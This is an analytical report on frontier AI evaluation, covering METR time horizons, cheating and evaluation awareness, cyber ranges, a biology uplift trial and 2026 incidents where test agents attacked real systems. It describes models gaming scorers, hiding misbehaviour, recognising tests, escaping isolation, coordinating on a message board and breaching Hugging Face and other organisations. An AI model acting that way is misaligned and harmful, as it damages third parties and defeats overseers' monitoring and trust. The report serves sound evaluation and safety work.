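OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. It also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

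OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that internal tests can block a commercially valuable model, but weaker evidence that the company's framework reliably produces such decisions. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it could keep selling Astra while it worked on the successor. A similar decision when OpenAI was behind its competitors and under little scrutiny would be a better test of the new process.

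### How companies respond to outside findings

The Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra decisions rested mainly on OpenAI's own tests. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examines what happens after outsiders find a problem. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The team identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models in these reports.

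The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Among them, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and credited the outside finding.

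They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. They also found some influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 per cent figure shows that for most serious findings, the public cannot check whether the company acted on them. It does not show that companies ignored 154 dangers. A company may fix a flaw quietly because a public explanation would help attackers, or announce a new safeguard without naming the evaluator who prompted it, and the study counts both cases as a missing response.

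Even a perfect record of changes would not show how much influence evaluators have, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without a particular finding. If a company adds a safeguard and thanks an outside evaluator, its own staff may already have found the same weakness and planned the same repair. This is plausible when most evaluations in system cards are internal.

Counting documented responses could greatly overstate or understate evaluators' influence, as two scenarios consistent with the public record show. In the first, 20 of the 25 documented responses would have happened anyway, and no company made a quiet change because of an outside finding. Evaluators would then have influenced the outcome in 5 of the 179 cases, or 3 per cent. In the second, 15 of the 25 would have happened anyway, but companies quietly acted on 40 other findings because of the evaluators. The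 figure would then be 50 cases, or 28 per cent.

Private records could narrow this range. Before an evaluator shares its results, a developer could write down its planned release date, the safeguards it plans and the problems it already knows about, and leave a dated copy with a third party. Comparing this record with the final decision would show which plans changed after the results arrived. The evaluator would then not get credit for repairs the company had already planned, though the comparison would not prove that the evaluator caused every change, because the company's own tests continue in the meantime.

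Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those used in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Anthropic's policy covers part of this by requiring outside reviewers to say where they disagree with a risk report and recommend ways to reduce the risk. But it sets no deadline for Anthropic to answer them and does not require it to delay a release while they disagree.

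## Whether the tests still measure what models can do

By mid-2026, some of the best-known tests had become too easy for the newest models. When a model passes almost every task, its score gives little idea how far its ability exceeds the hardest one. Other tests take so long that the models tested are out of date by the time the results appear. A score can also be misleading if the model cheated, recognised the test or reached its computing limit.

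### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR reports its main result as a time horizon. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

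METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

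*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever a professional does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. The people METR times are also new to the task, so they are more like freelancers than employees who know the project. A model's results also vary a good deal among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results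 on the rest.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. A model attempts each of them six times, which gives 30 results. But it often passes all six attempts at a task or fails all six, so the 30 results may be little more informative than five.

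With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of eight-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer. The formula gives a horizon of 185 hours if *b* is 0.7, 72 hours if *b* is 1 and 35 hours if *b* is 1.5. METR would have to build longer tasks and test the model on them to find out which is right.

The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but METR says broken tasks, restarts and checks for cheating usually stretch the work to at least one or two weeks, which is longer than several of the testing windows described earlier.

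### Cheating and the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons from the same attempts. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

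| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting these attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

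METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement may well be right, but an outside test is supposed to check the developer's results, and METR had to rely on them. The trend is also least useful when a model's capabilities jump suddenly.

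Cheating is common in cyber tests too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6 per cent of test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. For instance, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked computers that were not the target. In one case, a model's attempt to cheat reached beyond AISI's systems.

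AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, and because this monitor can miss cases, the rates are minimums. When the models were asked about the cheating, their answers did not reliably acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI's staff therefore also read the records themselves, and they believe no undetected cheating has inflated the institute's published results. AISI warns that this checking slows its work and could be hard to do properly under pressure to move fast.

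Cheating in a cyber test can be evidence of a dangerous skill. A model that breaks into the scoring software has shown some hacking ability, even if it has not shown that it could solve the task. An evaluator who records only a failure loses that evidence.

### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration of the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

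Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

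Chance could explain the improvement from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones. Two equally capable checkpoints with nine successes between them would differ by at least that much about 37 per cent of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because no model had completed it before. It also shows how quickly a negative result can become outdated, since AISI had reported only a month earlier that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

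Both networks lack active defenders, and the tests do not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. Completing the attack shows that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in, but AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI also expects tests without defences to become so easy that they no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, so it is developing simulations with monitoring and defenders who respond to the attack.

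AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks is nearly too easy to measure what models can do. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit on how much computing it could use. AISI keeps that limit when estimating time horizons because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one.

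### Harder replacement tests

Some evaluators have built tests that the newest models still often fail. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, models try to attack real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of Easy challenges, 30 per cent of Medium and 39 per cent of Hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. On Irregular's older Atomic suite, by contrast, Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once.

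Both models did at least slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for models. This makes the lack of Elite successes weaker evidence of a limit than it would be if the labels were accurate. An Elite challenge might be easy for a model for reasons the challenge's designers did not foresee.

In MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on the test and made progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Evaluators can check the result against the original program.

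While the AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models, its agents acted against real people outside the test. More realistic tests can therefore create new containment problems. The pause after the incident also took time that AISI could have spent replacing its older tests.

### A biology trial that newer models overtook

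Testing whether a model helps people in a real laboratory takes months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without language models. Both groups attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. They got no technical help and had to choose their own methods and materials. The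 staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with access to the models (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did. The success rate with access was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

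The interval is wide because the tasks turned out much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the success rate they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 317 people per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier, to reliably detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. This one had a quarter as many.

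Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. A statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but the partial results also suggest a benefit.

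Hong and colleagues also recorded why the models did not help more. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners did not always notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial's great strength is that it measures how much a model helps beginners in practice, which reveals problems that a test that only asks a model questions would miss.

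However, the trial did not measure the effect of later models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session and 13 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Better models may make fewer errors with DNA sequences, for example, and people may become better at using them.

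The eight weeks of laboratory work lasted about twice as long as AEF-1's 20 business days, so no developer could fit such a trial into a normal testing window. Trials like this are better suited to checking quicker tests. If a model with a certain score on a virology test gave beginners only modest help, evaluators have a rough reference point for that score. They would need another trial to find out how much a model with a far higher score helps.

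### How tools and computing budgets change a score

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may read and write during a task, which can make its score too low. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular gave models much higher limits, along with software that summarised their earlier work so they could keep track of it. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the expense comes mainly from repeating many tasks many times.

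AISI researchers then tested whether this holds outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same tools on five tests and let them resubmit their answers. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table compares the largest budget usual in published work with the study's larger one.

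| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

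The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the software tests were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens, raising the budget to 10 million improved results on these tests by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

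Cybersecurity fits that description well. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models in their data on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving as they approached the 50-million-token limit. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. These estimates use an 80 per cent success rate, so they are not directly comparable with METR's, which use 50 per cent.

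Small token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows in proportion to the time a person would take raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would take between 16 million and 40 million. A limit of 2.5 million would be enough for the one-hour task but would stop the model early in the 20-hour one. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

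These differences could change a decision about safeguards. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. At that steady rate, the model in the example would gain 5.4 points per doubling and need about 180 million tokens to reach 40 per cent. A well-funded criminal group could pay for that, and a score at 2 million tokens would badly underestimate what the group could do with the model.

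A generous test can also overstate a model's usefulness. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and gave credit if any of them was correct. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic in many cyber tests, because an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked. But a beginner asking about a laboratory procedure usually has no one to tell them which of several answers is correct.

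The study used simple methods and no further training, so a skilled attacker might get more out of the same models. Its design can show whether limited computing power is lowering a score, and roughly by how much. METR (2026) similarly says that a single score is enough if more spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if the gains are large. When results are still improving at an evaluator's largest budget, a model's failure to reach a threshold is weak evidence that it would also fail for a user who can spend more.

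### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results. The model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes tests of its tendencies too reassuring. It may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, which would make a test miss dangerous capabilities.

Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. They can also show models records of real evaluations and real use and ask which is which, as Needham describes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether a model tends to distinguish evaluations from real use and whether it is able to. The difference matters because a model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet never consider during the task whether it is being tested.

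In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to scheme against its developers. Scheming fell, but evaluation awareness rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects results from other sources. Scheming might have fallen partly because the model noticed the tests more often. The wiki also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1.

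Those figures cannot show whether awareness changes what a model does. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by suppressing some of Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with suspicious or artificial content. According to the wiki, mentions of being tested fell from 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. This is the best kind of evidence here, because the researchers changed the model's awareness and kept the task the same. However, suppressing the signals may also have affected other parts of the model's thinking, and the method requires white-box access.

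By 2026, counting how often a model mentions being tested had become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did. But further analysis suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized", according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Fewer mentions may mean that a model notices fewer tests or that it notices them without mentioning them.

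Evaluation awareness also helps explain why Apollo Research could not assess Opus 4.6 in the few days it had. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no extreme misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often said it was being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's potential for sabotage and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness more deeply.

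More realistic tests may make models less aware that they are being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that a filter for unrealistic scenarios in Petri 2.0, an automated testing tool, reduced this awareness by 47.3 per cent, and that OpenAI found far lower awareness in evaluations based on real use. But test environments contain many clues. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

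When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw that the model often reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI would probably also have caught something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means that no result from ordinary testing would fully reassure evaluators. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

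Sandbagging is harder to establish than awareness because evaluators have to know that a model could have done better. Researchers can test detection methods, such as further training, on models they have set up to underperform, so they know in advance which models are sandbagging. AISI compared ten detection methods this way in December 2025.

The 2026 findings above show that models can often recognise tests, and the experiment with Sonnet 4.5 suggests that recognition can change their behaviour. None of these findings is a confirmed case of a released model deliberately failing a dangerous-capability test. Small budgets and poor elicitation are the better-documented reasons why models score too low on capability tests.

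### Whether imperfect tests can still rank models

A common reply to these problems is that a test can compare models even if its scores are wrong in absolute terms. If every model gets the same tasks, tools and budget, a large improvement should still be visible. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly for this reason.

There is good evidence that the tests can still track models' progress. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best models' time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model changed the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate software tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend, so AISI could detect the jump despite the low limit. AISI has also used its tests to estimate that the best openly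 downloadable models trail the closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

But newer models gain more from extra computing, so setting the same low limit for every model hides more of the newer models' ability and makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

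A model's average score can also rise while its performance on some tasks falls. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. A model that ranks higher overall may therefore be less useful for one kind of attack and much more useful for another. A test also cannot rank two models that both pass nearly every task, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did on AISI's longest cyber tasks.

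Rankings are most useful when a new model is close in ability to one that people already use widely. If the older model has caused little harm and the new one is only slightly better, a developer has some reason to expect similar risks. METR made roughly this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument does not work for the first model to cross a threshold, because no earlier model has had the same ability.

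For that decision, a direct demonstration, such as Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, is more useful than a rank. A verified success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, even if the test is small or the model detects that it is being tested. A failure under the same conditions could still be due to a small budget, a poor prompt or a model that did not use its full ability.

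## When tests have harmed systems outside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the government institute AISI discovered that models had attacked real organisations or people during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations, and agents AISI was testing had tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. All three testers soon published detailed accounts, but most of the evidence comes from the testers themselves.

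### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work separately, on an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's investigation.

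OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's August 2026 summary, states that the company did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. A monitor that only watches does not lower a model's score, so OpenAI did not need to leave it off to measure capability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitors were not running because the company had focused its monitoring on internal coding work.

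OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, after staff repaired an internal service that agents had taken over. By the next day, agents had regained access to the internet and set up a message board to share what they found. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and a limited amount of private data. In the process, they misused an account at another company and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

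The agents were trying to pass their tests. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August account also lists the search for solutions as a main cause. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They had found a way to work out the flags within hours, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

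Many of the agents had tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. Neither pattern proves that impossible tasks caused the attack, but removing such tasks would be an easy precaution.

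Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90 per cent joined, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task. These figures are approximate. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read them. METR caught several errors in that analysis and expects it missed others.

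### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The table shows the main ones and what happened afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
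| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown attacker | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
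| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff let the test continue even though they had traced the suspicious activity to it and knew that the agents were using a message board. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test.

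METR's investigation did not cover the events of May or how well OpenAI responded, so the account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing details, but it may have left others out.

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, though on 29 July it found and stopped one version it had missed. On 25 July it halted training of the model and others derived from it. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, paused some training and introduced the 30-minute rule for serious alerts. These changes address the failures OpenAI reported, but METR's investigation did not cover whether they would work.

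### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a model had broken into real systems. All six runs used test environments from the company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

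In the most serious case, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company database. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

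Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions. The false statement in the prompt supports this view but does not explain everything the models did. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Each model faced a different scenario, so this is only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

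AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and they took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

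AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet it prohibited, and Out-Law reports that the institute lists this as one of five possible contributing factors. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The table compares the three testers' incidents. The date of AISI's disclosure comes from Cyber Daily.

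| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | April to July | 25–28 July |
| Tester | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular | AISI |
| Intended limits | No internet access or contact between agents | No internet access | Internet access allowed, but no access to AISI's other systems |
| Organisational failure | Tests continued after alerts, without monitoring of written reasoning | Nobody checked that the internet was off or watched the runs live | No live monitoring built for the test; internet policy not updated as models improved |
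| Harm | Stolen credentials, code and data; control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious code on 15 systems | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code; no resulting harm found |
| Time to detection | 11 days after agents regained internet access | At least 12 weeks for the earliest case | Up to three days |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |

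AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of the alert. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day its review found the first suspicious records. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports that the company temporarily halted AI training.

### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

The rate of misbehaviour implied by the accounts depends heavily on which agents are counted. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58 per cent of those on the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the total was 20,000, the rate would be 3.5 per cent.

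Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's 10 out of 122 are about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but all of AISI's agents worked on a hard task with open internet access. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access and has not published how many of those runs had the faulty connection. If only 600 did, the rate among them would be 1 in 100.

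AISI's runs also influenced one another, because later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, a difference that may partly reflect the influence of earlier runs on later ones.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed from April until the July review, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This count does not give a rate without the total number of runs.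 Three testers disclosed incidents within 15 days partly because one disclosure prompted another tester to search, so the cluster does not show that incidents became more common.

The incidents also don't show how often models would do this for ordinary customers. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These are the companies' own estimates, but the conditions in which a model runs clearly matter a great deal.

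### Why realistic tests are dangerous

Evaluators test what a determined criminal could do with a model by removing its safeguards and giving it tools and time. Each of these choices makes the test more informative but also increases the harm the model could do if containment fails.

Running more agents also raises the risk of an escape. Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 agents, and one in 1,000 attempts to get out of the test environment succeeds. If product safeguards keep attempts down to one agent in 10,000, the evaluator can expect one attempt, with a 0.1 per cent chance of an escape. If attempts are 100 times as common without the safeguards, the evaluator can expect 100, and the chance of at least one escape rises to about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.999^100).

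The attempts in the example are independent, but the agents at OpenAI shared their discoveries. One agent's success could therefore help hundreds of others, so the potential damage is much larger than a single escape would cause.

Evaluators make the fictional companies and networks in a test look authentic so that models won't recognise it as a test. As a result, a model that strays onto the real internet may have few clues that it has left the test. Anthropic's prompt made this worse by telling the models that they had no internet connection. Listing the permitted targets in the prompt would help a cooperative model stay within the test, but it would not be enough alone. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to one specified weakness, and agents still spent days trying to cheat.

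Evaluators can often make a test realistic without giving agents access to real systems, by supplying copies of the software agents need or building a simulated internet with targets that belong to the test. These substitutes cost more and leave out some of what an attacker could use. AISI is keeping internet access for some work but will require staff to justify it each time, with detailed controls on what agents can reach. This is a reasonable compromise if evaluators also report what the restrictions prevented them from measuring.

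### What a contained test needs

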